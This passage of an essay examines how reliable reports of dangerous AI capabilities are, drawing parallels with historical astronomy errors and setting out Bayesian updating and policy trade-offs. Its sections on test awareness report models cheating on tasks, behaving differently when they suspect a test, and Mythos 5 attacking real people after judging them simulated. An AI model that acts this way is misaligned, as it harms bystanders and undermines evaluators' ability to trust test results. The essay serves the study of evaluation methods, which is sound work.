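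Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found a hidden symmetry in the mathematics behind HAWK, which made the secret key easier to recover. HAWK's designers had published a small version for researchers to attack. The expected work of breaking that version fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic released a program that breaks it in under four hours on a 96-core server, according to The Hacker News (2026). The program then signs a message with the recovered key and confirms that NIST's software accepts the signature.

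The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote on his blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) that checking such an attack is "extremely easy", because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. A forged signature either passes verification or fails, so a sceptic does not have to trust Anthropic's choice of test or its scoring. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June. They confirmed it and withdrew the scheme on 29 July, the day after Anthropic published.

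The released program breaks only the small version. For the two full-size versions, Anthropic estimated that the attack reduces the work needed to break them from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸², which is still far beyond any computer. Anthropic's summary that the attack cut HAWK's key strength in half is loose, since those exponents fall by 28% and 37%. The designers could have restored the security by doubling the size of the scheme's parameters, but that would have reduced its efficiency, which was its main attraction. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, said in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that HAWK was not completely broken.

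The program proves that the weakness is real, but not how Anthropic found it. Readers have to take Anthropic's word that the model worked for about 60 hours, at a cost of around $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who did not specialize in this kind of cryptography. Human experts were also close. Daniël van Gent, who had worked on a possible attack with a colleague, thinks that only "one modest step" was missing, and Leiden University reports that a person reached similar results later the same week. HAWK is therefore firm evidence that Mythos Preview could take existing expert research to an important result, but weaker evidence that it could have started such research itself.

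On the same day, Anthropic published a second result that was much harder to check. Mythos Preview had found a faster attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Anthropic estimated that the attack was 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one, but it is still far too slow to run. The Hacker News explains that Anthropic tested parts of the attack and used those measurements to calculate the total computation required. The model took a week to find the attack, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. Green thought it was unclear how real the speedup was.

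### From tests to real attacks

Tests and demonstrations cannot show how often criminals use these abilities. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has forecast that fully automated advanced attacks are unlikely by 2027 and that skilled attackers will still need to be involved. It also thinks these attackers will almost certainly keep experimenting with automating parts of an attack, such as finding and exploiting flaws. In AISI's tests, a model carried out a long attack without human help once it had access. These results do not refute the forecast, because a model that takes over an undefended network may still fail against a defended one.

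Restricting Mythos Preview could keep such abilities from attackers only until models that anyone can download caught up. In one comparison, AISI found that a leading open model matched Opus 4.6 on individual hacking skills and the older Opus 4.5 on simulated networks, placing it four to seven months behind the best models. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. Judging by these gaps, withholding a model gives defenders only months to repair their software.

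In its April report, AISI urged organisations to take basic precautions, such as installing security updates regularly, controlling access and keeping thorough logs. Its tests do not show how well these measures would work against Mythos Preview, because the simulated networks were vulnerable by design.

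## What repeating a measurement corrected, and what it could not

Outsiders qualified one of Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview in two days, but they took nearly seventy years to work out what most of Oort's missing mass was. The table compares the seven cases, and its last column gives the time from the first report to the check that exposed the fault.

| Case | What failed | Direction of the error | What exposed it | How long it took |
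|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oort's density near the Sun, 1932 | The explanation | Too little gas, too many faint stars | Independent replication and a new inventory of stars and gas | Nearly 70 years |
| Babcock's curve of Andromeda, 1939 | The number and the explanation | Outer speeds too high | More spectra from the same telescope, then independent replication | 12 years to the first doubts, 31 to a good curve |
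| Van Maanen's rotating spirals, 1916 | The number, the discrepancy and the explanation | Motion far too large | Reanalysis of his plates | 7 years, then 19 |
| Meta's hacking tests, 2024 | The explanation, that low scores meant low ability | Too low | The same tests with better tools | 2 months |
| Fudan's self-copying test, 2024 | The explanation, that the models had crossed a red line (disputed) | Claim too strong | Criticism of the definition, then harder tests | 4 months to the first harder tests |
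| Biology demonstrations, 2023 | The discrepancy, for lack of a comparison group | Probably too high | Controlled trials | Under a year for written plans, under 3 for laboratory work |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The size of its lead in finding flaws; its lead in exploiting them held up | Probably too high | Tests of cheaper models | 2 days |

The numbers that Oort, Meta and the Fudan team measured held up, so repeating the measurements would have confirmed them without exposing the mistakes. The checks that found the mistakes changed something, such as the instrument, the person reading the plates, the model's tools or the definition of success. Mayall's close repeat of Babcock's measurements is a partial exception.

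### Could astronomers have measured again?

Astronomers could repeat these old measurements, just as anyone with the model and the test can rerun an AI test. At least six teams measured Andromeda's rotation between 1917 and 1970. Bertone and Hooper mention an early attempt by Francis Pease, who observed for 79 hours in 1917 and got a rotation curve that reached only 2.5 arcminutes from the centre, a fortieth as far as Babcock's.

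Astronomers lacked better instruments and people who wanted to use them. Repeating Babcock's work with his own spectrograph would have taken many more nights and produced measurements of a few more clouds, with the same large errors. The image tube made better measurements possible, but Rubin and Ford didn't have it until the 1960s. Van Maanen's critics could remeasure his existing plates without waiting for new equipment.

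AI researchers can run checks quickly and at low cost. Fort's scan of an entire operating system kernel cost less than $100. The slowest check in the AI cases was the laboratory trial of novices. It was slow for much the same reason as telescope work, because each new observation took up scarce time and skilled people.

Tests that are easy to repeat also let researchers change one thing at a time. Glazunov and Brand could separate the effect of tools from the effect of extra attempts. No astronomer in 1939 could have observed Andromeda with several different spectrographs to find out which part of Babcock's curve came from his equipment.

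### How much ten attempts can tell

Repeating a measurement works best against random error, and many AI results have a lot of it. One example is AISI's results for the two versions of Mythos Preview on the simulated network attack: the first succeeded in three of ten attempts and the second in six of ten.

The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value about 95% of the time. A standard formula gives an interval of about 11% to 60% for three successes in ten and 31% to 83% for six in ten, so the two overlap a great deal. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, their results would still differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons.

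More attempts narrow the intervals:

| Attempts | No successes | 30% successes | 60% successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% to 28% | 11% to 60% | 31% to 83% |
| 40 | 0% to 9% | 18% to 45% | 45% to 74% |
| 100 | 0% to 4% | 22% to 40% | 50% to 69% |

An evaluator would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of telling a true rate of 30% from a true rate of 60%. That many runs on a computer are easier to complete than that many nights at a telescope.

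The column for no successes matters most for safety. A model that fails ten times out of ten could still have a true success rate as high as 28%, which would not deter an attacker who can easily try again. By contrast, Mythos Preview's three successes in ten attempts show that it can finish the attack, though the wide interval around that rate leaves its reliability uncertain.

Even a hundred attempts at the same simulated network would measure only how often the model gets through that network. Evaluators have to build other networks to find out how it does on them. If the simulation makes the attack too easy, every attempt will have the same flaw.

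### Zwicky and a borrowed constant

Zwicky's work on the Coma Cluster shows how large a shared error can be without anyone noticing. In 1933 he estimated the mass of the cluster's 800 visible galaxies and calculated that they should move relative to one another at about 80 kilometres per second. Their observed speed was about 1,000 kilometres per second. Since the mass needed to hold the galaxies together rises with the square of their speed, the cluster seemed to need about 150 times the mass he had estimated.

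In 1937 Zwicky restated the problem as a mass-to-light ratio of about 500, which was 8.3 times too high because the Hubble constant he had borrowed was too large. That constant placed the cluster too near, which made the inferred mass 8.3 times too low and the inferred light about 69 times too low.

Observing another cluster did not expose the error. In 1936, Sinclair Smith found an average mass of 200 billion Suns per galaxy in the Virgo Cluster, while Hubble's estimate for a typical galaxy was 1 billion. Smith's result made it less likely that Zwicky had been misled by something peculiar to Coma. But when two astronomers use the same distance scale, their results can agree even if the scale is wrong.

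Improving the constant did not lower the ratio at first, either. In 1954 Schwarzschild recalculated the ratio for Coma with an updated constant and left out galaxies he suspected were not in the cluster. He got 800, which he called "bewildering high". His average galaxy had about nine times the mass of Zwicky's but only six times the light, so the other inputs had changed the ratio more than the better constant did.

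Zwicky's discrepancy survived the correction to Coma's distance because it was much larger than the distance error. Even the corrected mass-to-light ratio of about 60 is far above the 4 that Schwarzschild's table gives for the neighbourhood of the Sun. Zwicky would have had to place Coma 125 times too near for distance alone to explain the difference between 500 and 4. Van Maanen's result did not survive correction, because the systematic error was as large as the effect he reported.

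Repeated measurements still left the explanation open. Holmberg argued in 1940 that many of the fast galaxies were probably only passing through their clusters. Victor Ambartsumian later proposed that the clusters were flying apart, in which case astronomers could not calculate their mass from the galaxies' speeds. Others replied that the clusters would then have to be younger than the galaxies in them. According to Bertone and Hooper, many astronomers at a 1961 conference in California thought the discrepancy might be real, with unseen material supplying 90 to 99% of the clusters' mass, but they did not agree on a cause. The debate had shifted from the size of the number to its meaning, as it did much more quickly among Fudan's critics.

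### Faults in a test that everyone uses

AI companies share tests much as astronomers shared the Hubble constant. One of the most widely used was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems taken from repairs to open-source software. The model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and hidden tests check the repair. OpenAI used progress on such tasks as part of its framework for tracking serious risks, although SWE-bench Verified does not measure danger directly.

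To assemble SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 candidate problems, and kept 500. Less than two years later it abandoned the set, and it gives its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six experienced engineers had reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of those 138 problems.

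In about a third of the 138 problems, the hidden tests required details of one particular solution and so rejected other correct repairs. In one case, the tests required a function name that wasn't in the description. In about a fifth of the problems, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

OpenAI chose the 138 problems because a strong model kept failing them, so faults are probably rarer in the rest of the set. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, or 16% of all 500. A model that solved every sound problem and none of these 82 would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so part of the apparent slowdown in progress may have come from the test running out of problems a model could fairly solve.

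The second fault, which pushed scores up, was that models had evidently seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI tested one of its own models, one from Anthropic and one from Google, and all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning for at least one of them included information from the software's later release notes.

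So one error lowered the score and another raised it, and their balance could differ from model to model. Rerunning the test 64 times helped OpenAI decide which problems to inspect, but people had to read the problems to find out whether the model or the test was at fault. A second company running the same 500 problems would have reproduced both errors. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

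Test questions can be kept secret so that they don't leak, but then outsiders can't repeat the test, as with OpenAI's biology study. OpenAI now favours privately written tests for measuring progress. This protects the scores from the systematic error that leaks cause, but makes other systematic errors harder for outsiders to find.

### Tests and models that outsiders cannot get

To remeasure van Maanen's plates, Lundmark could go to the building where they were kept. Repeating an AI test exactly requires the tasks, the prompts, the surrounding software and the same version of the model. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that even a very detailed report may not be enough, because some or all of these may be private.

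Models whose weights anyone can download are the closest equivalent to stored photographic plates. Shanghai AI Lab could test the same two models as the Fudan team because Meta and Alibaba had published them, and someone else could test them again in ten years. A company can restrict access to a commercial model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, or replace it with another version under the same name. Once the company retires the model, outsiders can no longer rerun the original test, although they can still reanalyse any records the company has released.

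Outside testers with permission have also had limited access. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), these testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught recent incidents that arose earlier in development, and that outside evaluators need the same access as employees. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is trying to become such an evaluator, but its point about timing doesn't depend on that interest.

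Some companies have begun to give outside researchers access. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published in November 2026 by Transluce, a research group, describes a six-week arrangement for Transluce staff to work at OpenAI's offices and review the company's internal tests. Those tests cover behaviour such as deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks, so the pilot will not check what OpenAI's models can do in biology or hacking.

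In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people who had nothing to do with the task. It paused its highest-risk hacking tests and, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains, was ready to resume most testing around the start of October. By then it had restricted the agents' internet access further, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designed the tests. These precautions were sensible, but an agent with less access may do worse for that reason alone, so scores from before and after the pause may not be comparable even where the tasks are the same.

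### What company reports leave out

When outsiders can't rerun a test, they depend on the developer's account of it. The STREAM standard has 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. They include the number of questions, how evaluators graded the answers, which version of the model they used, how many times they ran it, how well people did on the same test, and what result would have changed the developer's conclusion.

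STREAM covers the quality of the report, not of the test, so a developer could describe a poor test perfectly. If some details would be dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and print that body's statement in the report. The independent body can then check the method, but everyone else still has to rely on its statement.

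Reed and colleagues applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports available, and all three predate the standard. The o3 report fully or partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The Opus 4 report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19.

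For each of 16 criteria, at least one of the three reports met it fully or partly, so the companies could improve considerably by copying one another. No report met seven other criteria. None gave an example question, a full account of the elicitation, or a concrete statement of which results would have proved its conclusion wrong. All three graders had helped to write the standard, and they admit that others might disagree with some of their scores, but they sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finishing.

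An example from Reed and colleagues shows why the missing details matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of virology problem-solving, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had the models pick one correct answer to each question. When the test's makers tried both models in a harder format, which requires picking every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Rerunning OpenAI's version would presumably have given another tie. OpenAI had said which format it used but not how the choice might affect the result, and the test's makers had not yet published their recommended method.

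The Gemini report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts and found that the model had beaten the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others. One of those comparisons favors the model because the experts took a harder version of the test. Even so, with the expert scores added, what had looked like modest improvement looks like expert-level performance.

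Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, reached a harsher verdict on the same generation of models in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (2025). His main complaint was that the companies reported strong results and then declared the models safe without explaining how the results supported that conclusion. For example, OpenAI's o3 matched or beat experts on three of four biology tests, but OpenAI said only that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help. It did not say what score would have shown that they could already do so.

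He also thought the companies' tests were missing too much of what their models could do. On part of a set of AI research tasks, METR scored Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.51, but Anthropic later scored the same model at 0.21. Anthropic scored its newer Sonnet 3.7 at 0.24, so the gap between the two testers' results was ten times the apparent gap between the two models. Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but did not explain why. Google DeepMind raised its score on its only test of this kind from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by counting several attempts instead of one.

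Stein-Perlman calls these examples cherry-picked, because the companies publish too little for a systematic comparison. The examples show that large gaps occur, but not that such gaps are typical. The higher figure is also not always the right one. Counting the best of several attempts makes sense if the user can tell which attempt worked, as with a program that either runs or doesn't. It makes less sense for advice that a novice cannot check.

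A commenter on the essay defended the companies' high thresholds. He argued that written tests don't require a model to remember and learn over a long project, so a model can match experts on them and still be of limited use in practice. The laboratory trial partly supports this, since novices did not get significantly further with the help of models that had outscored virologists on written tests. But the argument is about what the scores mean, and if the companies were relying on it, they could have included it in their reports for readers to judge.

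### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave differently if it thinks it is being tested, whereas a star moves the same way whether or not an astronomer is watching. Recent models often consider whether they are in a test. According to a Chinese news account, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs in one of the pre-release tests covered by AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

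That was an alignment evaluation, which looks at how a model behaves and not at what it can do. A model can also consider that it might be in a test without acting on the thought. Anthropic tried to measure whether the model acted on it by looking at the model's internal activity during Anthropic's own behavioural audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts showed a link between test awareness and a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier Anthropic models. cheema argues that readers can't correct for the awareness because Anthropic published little about how, or by how much, it had changed those choices.

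The evidence so far is mixed. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that offered an easy way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Here, telling the model about the test made it look better. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

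*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) found that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its success rate greatly, in one direction when the description was correct and in the other when it was false. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly, so some of the bad behaviour in tests may come from models trying to pass a test they have misunderstood.

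AISI's own incident suggests that a model's suspicion that it is in a simulation can also remove its restraint. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation to find out why the model had attacked real people. As in the original incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Repeating the test showed that the incident was not a one-off. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

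Test awareness is therefore a systematic error that is harder to allow for than weak elicitation, because evaluators don't know its direction in advance. Rerunning an identical test won't reveal it, because the clues will be the same each time. It is better to change the clues on purpose and measure the difference, as peralice and Hsu and Arnesen did. Like the cook's certified weight, this introduces a known change and shows how far the reading moves.

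None of these studies measured whether a model hides a dangerous ability when it suspects it is being tested. If a model did this, its score would be too low, and rerunning the test even a hundred times would give the same wrong score.

### When the thing measured changes

peralice had expected results about AI models to go out of date, but not as quickly as they did. A test of the previous model, Claude Fable 5.1, had found that the added line hardly mattered: it cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. Four days after peralice had written about models that go on cheating in obvious tests, Fable 5.2 behaved differently. Neither result need be wrong. Someone who tried to replicate the first on the newer model would appear to refute it, but would have measured something else.

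When a result about an AI model fails to repeat on a newer one, researchers need the old model to find out whether the first team made a mistake or the model changed. Astronomers didn't have this problem with Andromeda, because the galaxy did not change noticeably between measurements.

Findings about ability go out of date more predictably than findings about behaviour. Newer models have generally been more capable than the ones they replaced, so the next model is likely to repeat a genuine success and may also succeed where the earlier one failed. A 2024 report that GPT-4o and its rivals could not finish AISI's 32-step network attack would have been correct, but by April 2026 this was no longer true of the leading models.

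## How much weight an unreplicated report deserves, and when to act on it

Readers usually meet a claim about a dangerous AI ability before anyone outside the original team has repeated the test, and the model may be out of date by the time someone does. They still have to decide how far to believe the claim. Bayes' theorem, a basic rule of probability, gives the size of the change that a report should make:

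posterior odds = prior odds × P(report if true) / P(report if false)

The prior odds are the odds that the claim is true before the report appears, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. P(report if true) is the chance of seeing such a report if the claim is true, and P(report if false) is the chance of seeing one if it is false.

### Updating on a first report

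Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of new models can do some dangerous task. Evaluators report the ability in 80% of the models that have it and, by mistake, in 20% of the models that lack it. A report is therefore four times as likely if a model has the ability, so it raises the odds that the model has it from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31%.

Counting gives the same result. Out of 1,000 models, 100 have the ability and 900 don't. Evaluators report it in 80 of the 100 and in 180 of the 900. Only 80 of the 260 reports are right, because so many more models lack the ability than have it.

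If another team checks all 260 reports with a different test that has the same error rates, it will confirm 64 of the 80 true reports and 36 of the 180 false ones. A report confirmed by this independent test has a 64% chance of being true. But if the team reuses the original tasks and scoring, it may repeat the fault that caused a false report. If it does so for 70% of the false reports, it will confirm 126 of them along with the 64 true ones, and the probability that a confirmed report is true rises only from 31% to 34%. Shapley mistook this kind of repetition for independent support when he counted van Maanen's rotation of M33 as evidence for van Maanen's rotations of M101 and M81.

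A failed check is also weaker evidence when it shares the original's faults. With these figures, failure in the independent test returns the probability to 10%, while failure in the borrowed one lowers it only to 23%. Sometimes a check fails because of the people or machines doing it. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes an AI system, Faraday, that failed to replicate several results even though its developers were confident that the original work was rigorous.

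The prior matters as much as the report. The same report would raise a 1% prior to only 4%, but a 50% prior to 80%. Astronomers in 1939 had reasons to expect falling rotation curves, so Babcock's rising curve had a low prior. New AI models usually outperform old ones, so a claim that the latest model has gone a little further than its predecessor has a fairly high prior, while a claim of a sudden leap deserves more suspicion. A small advance may be alarming, but it is hardly anomalous, so the case for discounting anomalies barely applies to it.

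The calculation also has to be about one specific claim. The Fudan result was strong evidence that the models could copy themselves on a prepared machine. It was weak evidence that they could survive by themselves on the internet, with a likelihood ratio not far above 1, because a model without that ability could have passed the same test.

### Why famous mistakes give no error rate

The errors of Oort, Babcock and van Maanen don't show that most surprising measurements are wrong, and we can't get P(report if false) from them alone. An error rate needs a denominator, so someone would have to list all the surprising measurements that astronomers made in those decades, including the ones their colleagues readily confirmed and the ones everybody forgot.

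Historians remember van Maanen because his error was large and bore on the size of the universe, and Oort and Babcock because astronomers later accepted dark matter and looked for earlier work that pointed to it. If ordinary gas and faint stars had explained all the missing mass, few people would now read Babcock's thesis.

Selection of this kind can greatly distort an error rate. Imagine 1,000 surprising measurements, of which 50 are wrong. If textbooks describe 10 of the wrong ones and 5 of the right ones, two-thirds of the famous cases are mistakes, although the true error rate is 5%.

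Official corrections are no better as a guide. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, cite a study that found a retraction rate of 0.05% in AI and machine learning, but hardly anyone would believe that so few papers have wrong results. People find errors when they look for them, and *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) suggests that they seldom look. In a pilot sample of ten papers on making AI systems behave as intended, none cited an independent replication or outside audit of its central claim. Because the sample is so small, the true share that could cite one might be as high as 28%.

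### What replication projects have measured

Large replication projects mostly avoid the problem of fame because they choose which studies to repeat by a stated procedure. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) covers 274 claims from 164 papers. In 55% of the repeats, researchers again found a statistically significant effect in the original direction. Across thirteen definitions of success, the rate ranged from 29% to 75%.

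Replication rates vary as widely in other fields. *The Quantification of Replicability* (Alongi, Altoè and Parmigiani, 2026) reports that 61% to 83% of 18 economics studies replicated, depending on the criterion. In laboratory research on cancer, 40% of 97 positive results replicated, compared with 80% of 15 null results, and the typical effect was 85% smaller in the replication. So a first report may be right that an effect exists but greatly exaggerate its size.

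A replication rate of 55% can mean that more than 55% of the claims are true, because repeats miss some real effects. Suppose that a repeat confirms a true claim 90% of the time and a false one 2.5% of the time. Then about 60% of the original claims must be true to produce a rate of 55%. If repeats confirm true claims only 70% of the time, about 78% must be true. Repeats with larger samples miss fewer real effects. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) estimates that if the repeats in psychology and social science had used samples no larger than the originals, the expected replication rate would have been 46% instead of 53%.

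Studies of computer science mostly measure whether outsiders can rebuild the work at all. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a researcher who tried to reimplement 255 machine-learning papers from their text alone and succeeded with 63.5%. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) describes a study in which researchers reproduced 33% of AI papers that shared only data and 86% of those that also shared code. Missing code probably explains much of that gap, though people who publish their code may also be more careful. But according to *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026), a team that assessed nearly 750 papers on AI in computer security could run only 46% of the materials supplied, and 20% of the code it tested gave the published results.

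None of these figures can stand in for the false-report rate of a dangerous-capability evaluation. An evaluator can reduce random error by running the same model hundreds of times, while a psychologist has to recruit new people to repeat a study. When a program recovers a secret key, as in the attack on HAWK, anyone can also see that it worked.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) provides the closest evidence. It built 108 replications of reported incidents in which AI agents had caused harm, and ran five current models in them. The models still repeated many of the incidents. In repeat runs, every replication that had caused harm did so again, every harmless one stayed harmless, and none of 600 repeated control sessions caused harm, so random error appears to have been small. But repeating a simulation can't show whether it resembles the original incident, and the incidents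 were a selected sample, since people reported them because something went wrong.

Readers therefore have to judge the false-report rate from the test itself, by checking whether evaluators read the records of the successes, kept the answers out of the model's reach and included a comparison group. One careful test can be stronger evidence than a careless test and a replication together. With the earlier prior of 10%, a single report from a test with a 5% false-report rate gives a 64% probability that the capability is real, the same as two independent reports at 20%. At a false-report rate of 40%, a single report gives only 18%.

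### Who gains from the report

Incentives can change the rate of false reports even when no one cheats. *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, cites the finding from psychology that scientists gain more from new work than from repeating other people's. A team that finds nothing alarming may not bother to publish.

Suppose that five teams test the same model independently, each with the 20% false-alarm rate, and only those that find the dangerous ability publish. At least one team will almost certainly report the ability if the model has it, but there is still a 67% chance of a report if it doesn't. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.5, down from 4 for a single team, so a report raises a 10% prior only to 14%. Readers who knew that other teams had found nothing would lower their estimate further.

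Alarming reports can also attract funding for safety research or make a company's product look powerful. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, critics suspected it wanted publicity, but the company gave up sales. A report is somewhat less likely to be a false alarm when the company loses money by acting on it.

Commercial pressure more often favours reassuring reports, because a low score lets a developer release its model sooner and with fewer safeguards. Without falsifying anything, the developer can test the model only with safeguards on, or stop before its evaluators have found the best tools. McCaslin and colleagues note that evaluators often work under intense time pressure, and they compare the risk of selective evidence with cases from other industries. Merck, for example, obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years.

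Companies also control what reaches the public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, notes that developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. The paper also quotes legal guidance that warns companies that if engineers put possible dangers in writing, opposing lawyers can use the documents in court.

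The formula also applies to reassuring reports. Suppose again that 10% of models are dangerous, and that 95% of harmless models receive a reassuring report. If good tests let only 30% of dangerous models pass, a reassuring report lowers the probability of danger from 10% to about 3%. If weak elicitation lets 80% of them pass, the probability falls only to about 9%.

### When acting pays

A reader who thinks a claim is probably false may still have good reason to act on it, as people do when they insure a house that will probably never burn down. Acting pays when

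probability that the claim is true > cost of acting / loss avoided if it is true

In another invented case, a report claims that a company's new model gives dangerous help to criminals. If the report is true and the company does nothing, the damage will be $400 million. Extra safeguards would cost $10 million and prevent half the damage. Withdrawing the model would cost $110 million and prevent all of it. The table gives each step's expected gain over doing nothing, in millions of dollars.

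| Evidence so far | Probability | Add safeguards | Withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 10% | +10 | −70 |
| First report | 31% | +52 | +13 |
| Confirmed by a test with the same faults | 34% | +57 | +25 |
| Confirmed by an independent test | 64% | +118 | +146 |

Safeguards are worth their cost once the probability passes 5%. Withdrawing the model is better than doing nothing above 27.5%, but it is better than safeguards only above 50%, because it costs an extra $100 million to prevent another $200 million of damage. After the first report, the company should add safeguards and keep the model on sale.

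It should not wait for a replication before adding the safeguards. A failed independent check would return the probability to 10%, which is still above the 5% needed to justify them. Waiting would also reduce what the safeguards could save, by a sixth if the wait is two months and the damage would build up evenly over a year. The check is worth doing because it could change the decision about withdrawal.

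The probability that justifies safeguards also depends on whose losses are counted. If customers and strangers would suffer nine-tenths of the damage, the company's own losses would justify the safeguards only above a probability of 50%. A company that correctly calculates its own interest can therefore wait far longer than the public would want.

Astronomers had little reason to worry about when to act, because waiting for better data did little harm. They left Babcock's discrepancy largely alone for some thirty years, which may have delayed what they learned, but nobody was hurt and they could still measure Andromeda later. With AI, a much shorter delay can use up the time available. In hacking, models that anyone can download are only months behind the leading ones, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that developers can't recall such models once they have released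 them.

### The argument over waiting for evidence

The same report calls the problem facing governments an "evidence dilemma". AI abilities change quickly, while evidence about the risks "is slow to emerge and difficult to assess". Governments that act early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Many politicians and researchers want strong evidence before acting. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on the safety of advanced AI models, arguing that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". The investor Martin Casado wants governments to keep existing rules until they understand what risk AI adds to that of ordinary computer systems. In a 2024 article, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that policymakers should require a high standard of evidence for risks before adopting "highly committal" policies.

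This position makes sense for expensive rules that are hard to repeal, since a higher cost raises the threshold for acting. Its supporters can also object that the threshold formula makes the decision depend almost entirely on a guess about the possible loss, and hardly at all on the evidence. Anyone who puts that loss at a trillion dollars can justify a $10 million precaution at a probability of 0.001%, a standard almost any rumour would meet. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject estimates of the chance of disaster from highly advanced AI because there are no past data to calibrate them.

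Casper and colleagues reply that a high standard of evidence favours inaction. Some harms are harder to measure than others, companies disclose selectively, and much AI research depends on money from the industry that regulation would affect. A good record can also mislead, as when the space shuttle Challenger's nine successful launches reassured engineers before the tenth ended in disaster. Casper and colleagues compare recent calls for more evidence with statements from the tobacco and fossil fuel debates, where industries used scientific uncertainty to delay action.

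The comparison is a fair warning about motives, but it doesn't prove the argument wrong when sincere people make it. Doctors in 1965 already had a great deal of evidence from people who had smoked, whereas there is no comparable record of attacks by novices with chatbots.

Casper and colleagues make a stronger argument by distinguishing substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. They accept that scientific uncertainty can justify postponing substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because these produce the missing evidence and cost much less. They list 15 measures, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and reports of serious incidents. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine of them as of February 2025, and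 the UK and the United States one each.

They recognise the objections that paperwork is a burden and that the information could lead to stricter rules later. They answer that leading developers have already promised to do much of the work, and that a democratic society should not have to be protected from information. The burden objection is stronger for small companies, which have made no such promises and have fewer staff.

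The two sides disagree less about producing evidence than their quarrel suggests. Bommasani's 2024 article also called for incident reporting and monitoring, though Casper and colleagues complain that it gave regulators no particular role. After the veto, Bommasani helped write *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) as part of a working group that advised Newsom. The report recommended more transparency from developers, outside assessment of risks, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful events. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise asks policymakers to set up reporting by developers that generates evidence. The two sides still disagree, mostly about which duties should be compulsory and how much proof of danger should come first.

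### Anthropic's precaution in May 2025

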